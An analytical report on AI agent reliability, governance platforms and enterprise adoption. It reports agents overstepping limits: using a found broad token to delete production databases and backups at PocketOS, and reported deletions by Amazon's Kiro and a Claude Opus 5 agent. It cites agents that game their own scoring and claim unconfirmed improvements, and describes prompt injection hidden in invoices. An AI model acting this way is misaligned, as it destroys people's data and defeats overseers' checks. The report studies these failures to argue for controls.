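In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured how steadily agents perform. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers dropped another 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.

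Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. They scored consistency on each task by doubling the success rate, subtracting one and squaring the result. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

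Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had solved on other attempts. Over two years, new models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do the same task.

The rule of three still holds for an inconsistent agent, since it already assumes that failures come at random, but inconsistency limits what a company can do with the agent's record. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. A company could let the first agent work alone on the tasks it gets right, but it couldn't let the second work alone on any task.

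Their results on τ-bench are the closest to the invoice example, since the agents there issue refunds and charge fees. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

These tests are too small to support a promotion to level 5. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same 26 tasks are weaker evidence than runs of 130 different tasks. The tests also relied on a language model to judge violations and used only one harness for each set of tasks. Models released since May 2026 may be more consistent.

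Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to production. They add that engineers can't simply apply the usual methods for estimating failure rates, because those methods require a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and agents in ordinary use have none of these.

### When the tasks change

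The manufacturer's 3,000 clean invoices are evidence about similar invoices. If 2,000 came from one supplier that always uses the same form, they are weak evidence about other suppliers' invoices. A new supplier, a new currency or a change in sales tax would also make the record less relevant. In the Princeton tests, some agents failed when the researchers merely reworded a request, though most handled technical faults well. Researchers have also found that a model's effort can vary with how someone frames a task, so good work in a trial may not carry over to production.

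Prompt injection is a harder case, because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction to pay the full amount. A record of 3,000 invoices has a 74% chance of including none of these, so the agent could have a perfect record without facing an attack.

An attacker also has a reason to wait until the agent is promoted. While a clerk reads every recommendation, the clerk will probably catch a strange payment, so an attacker gains little by tricking the agent. Once the agent pays without review, the same trick is worth trying. The agent therefore works in more dangerous conditions after its promotion than it did while building its record.

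The company can test for this separately by having its security staff write 300 hostile invoices. If the agent resists them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, but only for the kinds of attack the staff thought of. A failure rate is also a poor guide to the damage, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it, perhaps against every company that runs the same agent.

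In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports that these attacks succeed less often as models improve but still sometimes work. He gives no figures. The Princeton researchers left deliberate attacks out of their study. Sycamore lists resistance to "adversarial inputs" among its research topics, so it presumably doesn't consider the problem solved either.

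### When the agent changes

An agent's record describes the version that produced it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and environment. A change to any of these could make the agent better or worse at a task it used to do well.

Clinton gives the example of an agent that helped Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. It could read logs, post messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and draft reports. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from the Claude Opus 4 model to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the responsible employee had arrived. Then, for the first time, it used Slack to ask a coding agent to produce a fix.

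The outcome was good. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic now uses this arrangement regularly. But the agent's earlier record gave no evidence of how well it would direct another agent, because the old version had never tried to.

This is especially a problem for Sycamore, which promises both that agents earn trust through their record and that its software keeps rewriting itself. According to a copy of Sycamore's X feed, Viswanath adapted the saying about never stepping into the same river twice. "No Sycamore software runs twice in the same enterprise," he said, because it is no longer the same software. The promised improvement is attractive, but it means a customer's evidence is always about software it no longer runs.

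How much this matters depends on how often the software changes. If the manufacturer's invoice agent changed every working day, each version would handle about 70 mismatched invoices. Even if it got them all right, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 4%. If the agent changed once a year, the company could collect 18,000 results for one version and get the limit below 0.02%. Sycamore hasn't said how often its customers' software rewrites itself. Viswanath says in his launch essay that Sycamore's own team has moved from two-week to daily development cycles, but customers' agents may change less often.

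Sycamore could reasonably reply that most changes are small, and that a fix for late warehouse records shouldn't erase everything the company has learned about the agent. A manager doesn't put an employee back on probation after a training course. But people's habits are fairly stable, and a manager can usually guess what a course will affect. A new line in a language model's instructions can change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated, so the company has to test whether a change was small.

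### Mistakes that nobody notices

The rule of three gives an upper limit only on the rate of failures that reviewers would notice. If they catch half of an agent's mistakes, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 2%.

Some mistakes are especially easy to miss. The hinge supplier will complain if the agent pays it $3,500, but may say nothing if the agent pays it $4,000. A company that relies on complaints to find errors would conclude that its agent never overpays.

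The evidence also gets weaker as the agent gains autonomy. While the agent observes, the clerk decides without seeing its answer, so their agreement is some evidence that the agent is right, although both may have made the same mistake. Once the agent recommends, the clerk sees its answer first and may accept it without checking. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about level 4, where users who have lost interest may approve whatever they are shown. Once the agent acts alone, nobody checks its work unless the company arranges it. SiliconANGLE describes Sycamore's agents as heavily monitored at first and then gradually given more freedom. If the company monitors agents less as they gain freedom, it will have the least evidence about their work when their mistakes can do the most damage.

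Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes in real use. The company studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

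Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, and the study is the most encouraging evidence for progressive trust, since people seem to extend autonomy gradually without being told to. But part of the rise may come from people changing a default setting they disliked. Those who had bad experiences may also have left before their 750th session. The study measures how much trust people gave, which may be more or less than the agent deserved.

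Programmers can also check an agent's work more easily than clerks can, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust in those fields. To check an invoice for 940 hinges, the manufacturer's clerk needs someone to ask the warehouse whether they arrived or count them.

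It seems unwise for companies to let agents judge their own work, even though it could save time. *Foundry*, by Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, studies groups of agents working on long research problems. It reports that without an outside evaluator, agents exploit weaknesses in their own scoring and claim improvements that independent checks don't confirm. In the paper's system, agents can only propose results, while the host program checks them and keeps the shared record of what the agents have established.

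With this arrangement, their agents improved a bound in one of Erdős's mathematical problems, produced the fastest entry for a graphics-chip programming task, and matched the best known result on a biology problem. These are favourable cases, because a program can score each answer. Building such an evaluator for invoices would be much harder, since the correct answer may depend on a phone call made years earlier. But the principle still applies, because if the kernel that rewrites Sycamore's software also decides which agents to promote, a flaw in its measure of success will affect both the code and the promotions. The customer should keep some test cases that the platform can't access.

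### What a mistake costs

The rule of three counts a one-cent rounding error and a payment to a thief as one failure each, so a company has to estimate how much different mistakes would cost it before deciding how many clean runs are enough.

Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour, so a five-minute check costs $3.33. If the typical mistake is to overpay by $240, as in the hinge example, the checks cost more than they save once the agent's failure rate is below about 1.4%. It would take about 220 clean runs to establish that the rate is that low. If a mistake costs $5,000, the failure rate has to be below about 0.07%, which takes 4,500 clean runs and 375 hours of checking to establish. At $50,000 per mistake, the company needs 45,000 clean runs, which is two and a half years of the manufacturer's mismatched invoices.

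This calculation overstates the clerks' accuracy, since it assumes they catch every mistake. It also treats mistakes as independent, which is reasonable for a tired clerk's slip but not for an agent that misreads a new tax rule, because the agent will repeat the mistake on every invoice until someone notices. Still, the calculation suggests why Sycamore might not want to publish a single threshold, since the right number could differ by a factor of 200 within one accounts department.

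### Smaller promotions

A company can deal with many of these problems by relying less on the record. The most useful step is to grant autonomy by type of action. The manufacturer's agent could look up deliveries by itself after a few hundred good results, query the warehouse after a few hundred more, and still ask before paying. Clinton recommends going further and removing the most dangerous actions altogether. If an agent has no delete function, a hostile email can't trick it into using one to delete the database.

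The drawback is that each type of action needs its own record. If the company wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% for ten types, it needs 30,000 clean runs and 2,500 hours of checking. A permitted action can also lead to one the agent isn't allowed to take. Anthropic's incident agent had no permission to change code, but it used a Slack message to get code written. The company therefore has to consider how people and other agents will respond to the actions it permits.

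It is sensible to start with actions that the company can undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a useful distinction here.

According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, whether someone can reverse an action depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who approved it. For example, a payment is no easier to recover if a clerk signed off on it.

Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents its customers had built, and classified 0.8% as irreversible. If that is typical, a company could withhold irreversible actions from its agents and still automate nearly everything. But Claude did the classifying, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. In accounting, the irreversible step is often the purpose of the work. An agent might make 20 harmless lookups and then one payment,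 so about 5% of its actions would carry almost all the risk.

A company can sometimes make an action reversible. The manufacturer could hold each payment for three days before sending it, which would give clerks time to cancel. The manufacturer would lose some discounts for early payment, and the delay would only help if someone checked the held payments.

One way to handle software that rewrites itself is to reset trust after each change. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed, though renewal would be faster for minor updates. If applied strictly, this rule would prevent an agent that changes daily from ever earning lasting autonomy.

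Resetting takes less work if the new version replays old cases. Suppose the old version got 3,000 invoices right and the new version gives the same answers on all of them. By the rule of three, the two versions should then differ on less than 0.1% of all invoices. The old version's failure rate was also below 0.1%, so the new version's should be below 0.2%, though with somewhat less than 95% confidence. Nobody has to check the 3,000 answers again. If the versions disagree on 30 invoices, a clerk can review those in two and a half hours.

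This could preserve much of Sycamore's promise, and the company's tests before deployment may already include something similar, but it has limits. The invoices have to be new to the process that rewrote the agent, or the new version may simply have learned the answers. An inconsistent agent might match on one replay and differ on the next, so the company should run each case several times. And if the new version asks the warehouse something the old one never asked, the stored records won't contain a reply.

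Finally, the company can keep checking a random sample of the agent's work after promotion. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a day, checking 50 takes just over four hours. If the failure rate rises to 1%, the sample will include at least one failure on about 40% of days. The company would find out after two or three days on average, after the agent had made about 25 mistakes. A rise to only 0.1% would take about 20 days to detect.

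It makes more sense for the company to check every large payment and a random selection of the small ones than to check only the cases on which the agent is unsure. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each customer service task in τ-bench, and most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Checking the large payments and the random selection would take a clerk half of each working day for as long as the agent runs, and the company should count that time before deciding how much the agent saves.

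## Why do companies struggle to put agents into regular use?

According to SiliconANGLE's account of the launch, Sycamore says AI models can already act by themselves, but most large companies hesitate to let them because they lack the means to govern them. If that is right, a company that buys good governance tools should see its pilots move into production. Governance will help much less if pilots stall mainly because agents make mistakes, can't connect to old systems or save too little money.

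### How many companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in May and early June. At companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Another 33% said their organisation was experimenting with agents or running pilots, down from 43%. The figures for smaller companies hardly changed.

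So more large companies were scaling agents than were still trying them out, which doesn't fit the idea that the industry is stuck in demonstrations. But a company counts as scaling agents even if it extends them within only one department, and no more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling in any single function. The respondents ranged from chief executives to people who manage nobody, and some may not have known what other departments were doing.

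Vendors' surveys find higher rates of use. CrewAI, which sells software for building and managing agents, surveyed 500 senior executives, and 65% said their organisations already used agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 595 people at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
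| McKinsey | 1,035 people at smaller companies | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| CrewAI | 500 senior executives | Already using agents | 65% |
| Futurum Group | 820 people who make decisions about AI | Researching, piloting or deploying agents | 65% |

CrewAI's results are hard to reconcile. While 65% of the executives said they were using agents, 81% said adoption was fully scaled or expanding across teams, so at least 16% apparently said this without using agents yet. According to CrewAI's release on Business Wire, organisations had automated an average of 31% of their workflows with agents. If the non-users had automated nothing, the users must have averaged nearly half. All 500 executives planned to expand their use of agents in 2026, which suggests that the group was unusually keen.

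### The two meanings of Futurum's 65%

Two Futurum Group articles about the security company Palo Alto Networks use the 65% figure inconsistently. *Prisma AIRS 3.0* reports that 65% of organisations are researching, piloting or deploying agents, and that 26% name security and data privacy as their top concern. *Is Palo Alto Networks Betting the Future on Agentic AI Security Platforms?* first gives 65% as the share naming security and data privacy as their top concern, then, a few paragraphs later, as the share researching, piloting or deploying agents.

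Futurum Group's press release *Futurum Survey Finds Organizations with a Chief AI Officer Are Nearly 3x* (2026) reports that security and data privacy were the top concern about agents at every stage of deployment, chosen by 21% to 28% of respondents. The overall share must fall within that range, so it could be 26% but not 65%. The 65% may have chosen security as one of several concerns, but it seems more likely that 65% is the adoption figure and was put in the wrong sentence.

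Both articles also get the sample size wrong, giving 838 people instead of the 820 in the release. The release describes a subgroup of 109 as 13.3% of the sample, which fits 820 but not 838. The 838 people answered the previous year's survey, Futurum Group's *1H 2025 AI Platforms Decision Maker Survey*. A language model wrote both articles, and Futurum attached a notice to each saying that no editor had reviewed it.

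Even the correct figure of 65% is weak evidence of how many companies use agents in production, because it includes companies that are only reading about them. A better figure in the release is the share of organisations that had reached the stages of agent use that Futurum calls "Orchestrating" and "Autonomous Ecosystem". That share was 78% among the 109 organisations with the most mature use of AI and 13.1% among the others, or about 22% of the whole sample, roughly a third of the headline number.

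Surveys about security risks need the same care. In AvePoint's *The State of AI in 2026*, 88.4% of organisations had suffered a security breach related to AI agents within a year. That is more than the 73% of large companies in McKinsey's survey that used agents at all, even experimentally. The groups differ, as AvePoint surveyed 750 IT leaders in finance, healthcare and government. But AvePoint also sells data protection software, and it may have counted quite minor events as breaches.

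### Gartner's forecasts

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls, only the last of which is a governance problem.

Gartner also polled 3,412 webinar attendees in January 2025. Nineteen percent said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% cautiously and 8% not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. These answers are about investment, so they can't support a cancellation rate. But a year later AlgeriaTech, citing another publication, said the forecast was based on this poll and described the attendees as more than 3,400 organisations that had invested in agents. It also reported that the forecast was coming true.

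Nobody can know yet whether companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects. The forecast's deadline is a year away, and there appears to be no public count of cancelled projects. McKinsey's figures don't refute the forecast, because a company that tries ten agents, cancels five and expands the other five is scaling agents even though it cancelled half its projects. That might be a healthy result, since companies run pilots to find out what to drop.

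In a second forecast, Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident in production. Unlike the first, this forecast counts companies rather than projects, so a company with 200 agents would count if it put just one back under supervision. Progressive trust should lead to such demotions whenever an agent's work gets worse.

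Gartner also warns against too much governance. When a company restricts a simple agent that summarises documents as tightly as one that makes payments, the controls slow down useful projects or keep them from reaching production, and employees start building agents without telling anyone.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the company was using an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened.

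The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent's single command deleted the production database within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups. The next day, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

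Crane wrote this while the data was still missing. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reported that the company later recovered all of it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists "significant data loss", but the loss was temporary.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer one, while Abdelwahab says it did but made the choice hard to see. Isolating the agent would also have worked, because it was fixing a test system and didn't need to read unrelated files or reach production. Human approval would have prevented the deletion too, while logs would only have helped afterwards. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which customers could undo them. The agent's command bypassed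 this delay, which Railway has since extended to such commands.

Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion. The agent's rules forbade destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so an agent could have followed that rule as written and still destroyed the database. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

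Sycamore's platform could in principle have supplied the missing controls, but only if PocketOS had run the agent on it. The agent ran in a programming tool instead and used a token it found on the user's machine. Railway made the lasting fix by changing how its system handles deletion requests from any program.

### Amazon and a Swedish television show

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business had an outage that the Financial Times later traced to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. An anonymous source told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the employee using it had broader permissions than expected.

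Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured access controls and that this could have happened with any tool. It said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, but neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything. Both accounts could be true. Too much access is dangerous with any tool, but an ordinary program deletes an environment only if someone has programmed it to.

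Better permissions would have prevented the outage, and a second person's approval, which Amazon now requires for access to production, might have too. But approval only helps if people check what they approve. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. It found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

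Amazon's case is awkward for Sycamore's argument. Amazon sells access controls to other companies, so it almost certainly had the infrastructure to restrict an agent. It set the controls wrongly, and a customer could make the same mistake with Sycamore's.

A third case, from October 2026, is less certain. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent deleted the season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had also failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage, which survived. The channel, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports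 that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

If the newspaper's sources are right, Mastiff could have prevented this by giving the agent a copy of the files or requiring approval for deletions. A working backup would have limited the loss to an afternoon instead of a season.

All three companies had already given agents access to their live systems, and would have been better off hesitating more. The incidents are therefore good evidence that weak governance causes damage, but not that it delays adoption, though they may have made other companies hesitate. Such stories also can't be used to estimate how often agents do damage, because nobody reports the times when nothing goes wrong.

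### Three other reasons a pilot might stall

Suppose the furniture manufacturer's invoice agent has been in a pilot for six months. By Sycamore's explanation, the agent works but the security department won't give it access to the payment system. If that explanation is right, agents that only read data should reach production easily while those that can act stay in pilots, and companies with strong controls should be further along in deploying agents.

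Some survey evidence supports this. ASIS International, summarising a Ponemon survey from March 2026, reports that only 38% of respondents' organisations had fully or partly adopted agents, and that 43% lacked proper controls for managing them. In KPMG (2026), 91% of business leaders said that concerns about security, privacy and risk would influence their AI strategy. But such concerns don't necessarily prevent adoption. In Futurum's survey, security was the top concern even among the organisations that had deployed agents most widely.

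The pilot might instead have stalled because the agent gets too many invoices wrong, but reliability doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. If it were, better models should have helped companies of all sizes, since every company can buy the same ones. In McKinsey's survey, the share scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points at large companies and by one point at smaller ones. Futurum found that 58.5% of the organisations that considered themselves ahead of their peers had concerns about agents' reliability, compared with 50.5% of those that considered themselves behind. The second group had only 105 organisations, so the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that unreliable agents are holding the slower companies back. More likely, companies discover reliability problems once they use agents for more of their work.

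The obstacle could also be the company's own data and systems, such as warehouse records full of errors or accounts that run on a 20-year-old program staff are afraid to change. If so, slower companies should report more of these problems, and in Futurum's survey they did. Trouble connecting to old systems was 13.1 points more common among organisations that considered themselves behind, and trouble getting staff to adapt was 12.4 points more common. These were the largest differences Futurum found between the two groups, so chance has probably exaggerated them somewhat, but they are the most direct evidence of what separates slow companies from fast ones.

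CrewAI's survey supports this. TechIntelPro reports that the executives' main barriers were data readiness and integration (35%) and a shortage of skills (33%). Security and governance ranked first, at 34%, among the factors that mattered most in choosing an agent platform. Companies may therefore choose a platform for its governance but need to solve data and integration problems to get it working. An older Cloudera survey, reported in Digitalisation World's *AI agents break cover*, had more mixed results, with data privacy at 53%, old systems at 40% and cost at 39%.

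Finally, an agent may work safely but save too little to be worth the trouble. Companies would then use more agents without earning more, which is roughly what Tinkoff and colleagues found. Only 37% of respondents said AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of large companies scaling agents had risen by almost half. About 20% said running costs had limited their use of AI.

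The 37% covers all uses of AI, including chatbots, and profits may take more than a year to appear. People were also much more positive about their own work, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. But the 37% suggests that getting agents into use is only part of the problem. Among the 6% of organisations that gained most from AI, nearly three quarters had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others.

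These explanations overlap. If the manufacturer doesn't trust its agent to pay invoices, a clerk still has to check every one, and the agent saves almost nothing. The finance manager would then report an unclear payoff, even though the underlying problem was governance. A small payoff can also lead to weak governance, since nobody will pay for elaborate controls on an agent that saves $500 a month.

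Large companies tend to have more old systems and stricter security departments, so problems with integration and governance should hold them back more than smaller companies. They are still ahead in using agents, probably because they can afford the people to deal with both problems. This makes it less likely that most companies are waiting for one missing product.

On balance, the evidence tentatively suggests that most pilots stall because of problems with integration and payoff, and that governance matters most for agents that can do something expensive. These surveys mostly covered concerns rather than why particular projects stopped, so companies' own records of cancelled pilots would be much better evidence. Sycamore might benefit even if its diagnosis is partly wrong, since it also promises to build the connections to old systems. But that work is slow and differs for each customer,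 and SiliconANGLE named it as the company's likely biggest challenge in its report on the launch.

### Whether better models reduce the need for control

What happened at PocketOS is a reason to doubt that better models will make agent platforms unnecessary, because an agent's capability can cause harm as well as its mistakes. Crane emphasises that the company was using Anthropic's flagship model of the time. A weaker agent might have given up when the login failed, but this one was capable enough to search for a token, recognise what it had found and write a working command.

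A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a developer's production system with the test system and destroyed the database. The agent again had far more access than it needed, and backups restored only part of the data.

Newer models may still make such mistakes less often per task, but companies will also give them more tasks. Suppose a better model cuts the manufacturer's rate of serious mistakes from 1% to 0.1%. At 1,500 invoices a month, serious mistakes fall from 15 to one or two. But if the company then gives its agents 30,000 tasks a month, the total rises to 30. The total falls only if the number of tasks grows less than tenfold, and the new tasks may well be riskier.

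Better models change which controls are worthwhile. As mistakes get rarer, having a clerk approve every step becomes harder to justify. An access token with narrow permissions remains worthwhile because it takes the same effort to set up however good the model is, and it still limits the damage from the remaining mistakes.

Coding agents also make it easier for companies to write their own software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Companies might do the same with the software that controls their agents, so a greater need for governance won't necessarily mean more sales for Sycamore. A narrower token and a two-day delay would have saved PocketOS, and a company with five agents can set up those controls by hand. Doing so for 500 agents across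 dozens of systems would be much harder, so companies with that many agents have the best reason to buy a platform.

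## Who else sells such platforms, and how does Sycamore differ?

By late 2026, a company that wanted to manage hundreds of agents could choose from many platforms, sold by companies including AI model makers, cloud and business-software companies, security companies and other startups. When OpenAI entered the market in February, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* noted that nearly all enterprise software vendors had a tool for building agents.

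### The model makers

OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents, less than eight weeks before Sycamore announced its funding. OpenAI wrote that companies are slowed by how they build and run agents, not by the intelligence of the models. Sycamore gives almost the same reason for its own product, so this reasoning doesn't distinguish it from OpenAI.

Frontier connects to a company's data stores, customer records and internal applications, so all its agents work from the same information. The agents can handle files, run code, use other programs and remember past work. Evaluation tools show managers which agents are doing well. Each agent has its own identity and explicit permissions, and OpenAI promises on its product page to keep detailed logs of what agents do. These features cover at least four of Sycamore's five stages.

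Unlike Sycamore, OpenAI also named its early customers, including HP, Oracle, State Farm and Uber, and a State Farm executive endorsed the product in the announcement. But Frontier was open only to a limited set of customers at first, with wider access promised within months. The DeepLearning.AI article *Management for Agents* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the terms. By November 2026, OpenAI was pairing Frontier customers with engineers who work inside their teams and come from a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, so even OpenAI apparently can't sell Frontier as software that customers set up themselves.

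When Frontier launched, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it would open the platform to other vendors' models and tools. OpenAI's announcement said that Frontier could manage other vendors' agents, but a platform could keep track of an agent that runs on a rival's model and still use only its own maker's models for the agents it builds. A buyer should ask both which agents the platform can manage and which models and tools it can use.

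OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a separate service that the company released in September for programmers who want to build agents into their own products. The service runs agents on OpenAI's computers and can keep them working for days. Anthropic competes for many of the same customers with agents such as Claude Code.

### Microsoft and the business-software companies

Microsoft Agent 365, announced in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), is mainly for governing agents that a company already has. Each agent gets an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins, and Entra limits the agent to the access it needs. Other Microsoft products monitor for attacks and protect data.

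The furniture manufacturer could use Agent 365 for its invoice agent even if another company had built the agent. Microsoft lists SAP, ServiceNow, Workday and Databricks among the vendors whose agents work with the product. When Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) also began previewing a feature that finds agents employees have set up without approval, on their own machines or in the cloud. That feature might have found the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but finding an agent doesn't stop it from using a token it comes across.

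In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May, or about 250,000 a day. No independent vendor is likely to match that soon. But a registered agent may be idle or trivial, and the same post lists what customers now want to know about their agents, including who owns each one and whether it is worth its cost. A company that could answer those questions would already have fairly good governance.

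Amazon, Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow are in this market too. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is a set of tools for building, testing, deploying and monitoring agents. VentureBeat considered AgentCore's choice of models a significant advantage over Frontier, because an agent can use a different model for each task.

Salesforce also calls its approach an "operating system". It uses language models for tasks that need judgment and ordinary software with fixed rules for tasks that need consistency. This would suit the manufacturer, which doesn't need an agent for its 8,500 matching invoices a month.

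### Security companies

Palo Alto Networks and Okta treat agents as a security problem. SiliconANGLE's *The agentic era* (2026), an enthusiastic article by the analyst Zeus Kerravala, describes Prisma AIRS 3.0, which Palo Alto Networks launched in March. The product searches for agents in cloud services and business applications, checks whether they have more permissions than they need, and runs simulated attacks on them. According to the article, it would also cover employees' own computers through Koi, a company Palo Alto Networks was then acquiring.

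The company also sells a web browser that can distinguish a person's actions from an agent's. In Kerravala's example, the browser would block an unauthorised $5,000 invoice and identify whether a person's instruction or the agent itself was at fault. Assigning fault sounds difficult, because if a finance manager tells an agent to "clear the backlog" and it pays a disputed invoice, both have contributed to the mistake. A browser also can't observe an agent that sends commands directly to another company's system, as the agent at PocketOS did.

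Okta, which sells login and identity software, argues that companies should manage agents' identities separately from any one agent platform. It warns about passwords and access tokens left in configuration files and prompts, and about agents that inherit broad permissions from shared accounts. PocketOS had both problems. Okta profits if customers accept this argument, but the PocketOS incident supports it.

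Sycamore's angel investors include BJ Jenkins, the president of Palo Alto Networks, and Frederic Kerrest, a co-founder of Okta. Jenkins's position is more awkward because he helps run a company that, like Sycamore, offers to monitor agents and control what they can do.

Jenkins's investment isn't necessarily a conflict. Palo Alto Networks secures agents that other companies build, and Sycamore wants to build them, so a customer could use both. But a buyer should know about the investment before relying on either company's advice about the other. The buyer also shouldn't read it as a sign that Palo Alto Networks prefers Sycamore's design to its own, since Jenkins may simply have thought Sycamore would make money.

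### Startups

Coverage of Sycamore's round named Maisa AI and Isara as rivals. Another startup, Asymptote Labs, is entering the same market with a much narrower offering. According to AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026), Asymptote's free program, Beacon, records what agents do in Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and more than 20 other harnesses, and converts the records into one format. The company also sells a product that uses these records to detect and block risky actions.

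Asymptote doesn't need to persuade anyone to change how they build agents. An engineer at PocketOS could have kept using Cursor, and a rule against deleting storage volumes might have stopped the command. But someone would have had to write that rule beforehand, and PocketOS's own rules didn't cover this kind of deletion.

### How Cloudflare OS limits an agent

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, has published the design of its agent platform in much more detail than Sycamore has. Jones and Carter write in *Cloudflare OS* that the company gave the first version to all its staff in May 2026 and thousands of them use it every day. Cloudflare then rebuilt the platform and released the code for anyone to use, as InfoQ reported in August (*Cloudflare OS*, 2026).

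In many computer systems, a program can do whatever the person running it can do. If the manufacturer's finance manager starts an invoice agent on such a system, the agent can, like the manager, see salaries, change bank details and approve payments. It needs perhaps a tenth of that access, and the rest only increases the damage that could be done by an attacker or by an agent that has misunderstood its task.

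An agent in Cloudflare OS starts with no access to any resource. It has to request each one it needs, and a person grants or refuses the request. Each grant is called a capability, and it lets the agent use one resource under specific conditions. The invoice agent might receive one capability for reading purchase orders and another for reading the warehouse's delivery records. It can't reach the payroll system without a capability for that system.

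A program called a Gatekeeper enforces the conditions. Each Gatekeeper handles one outside service and holds the password or token for that service, which the agent never sees. To read an order, the agent calls a function, and the Gatekeeper checks the request, fetches the order and records that the agent read it. The Gatekeeper can also hide certain fields, limit how often the agent makes requests, or hold an action until a person approves it. The manufacturer could let its agent propose payments, hide suppliers' bank details from it, and have a clerk approve each payment.

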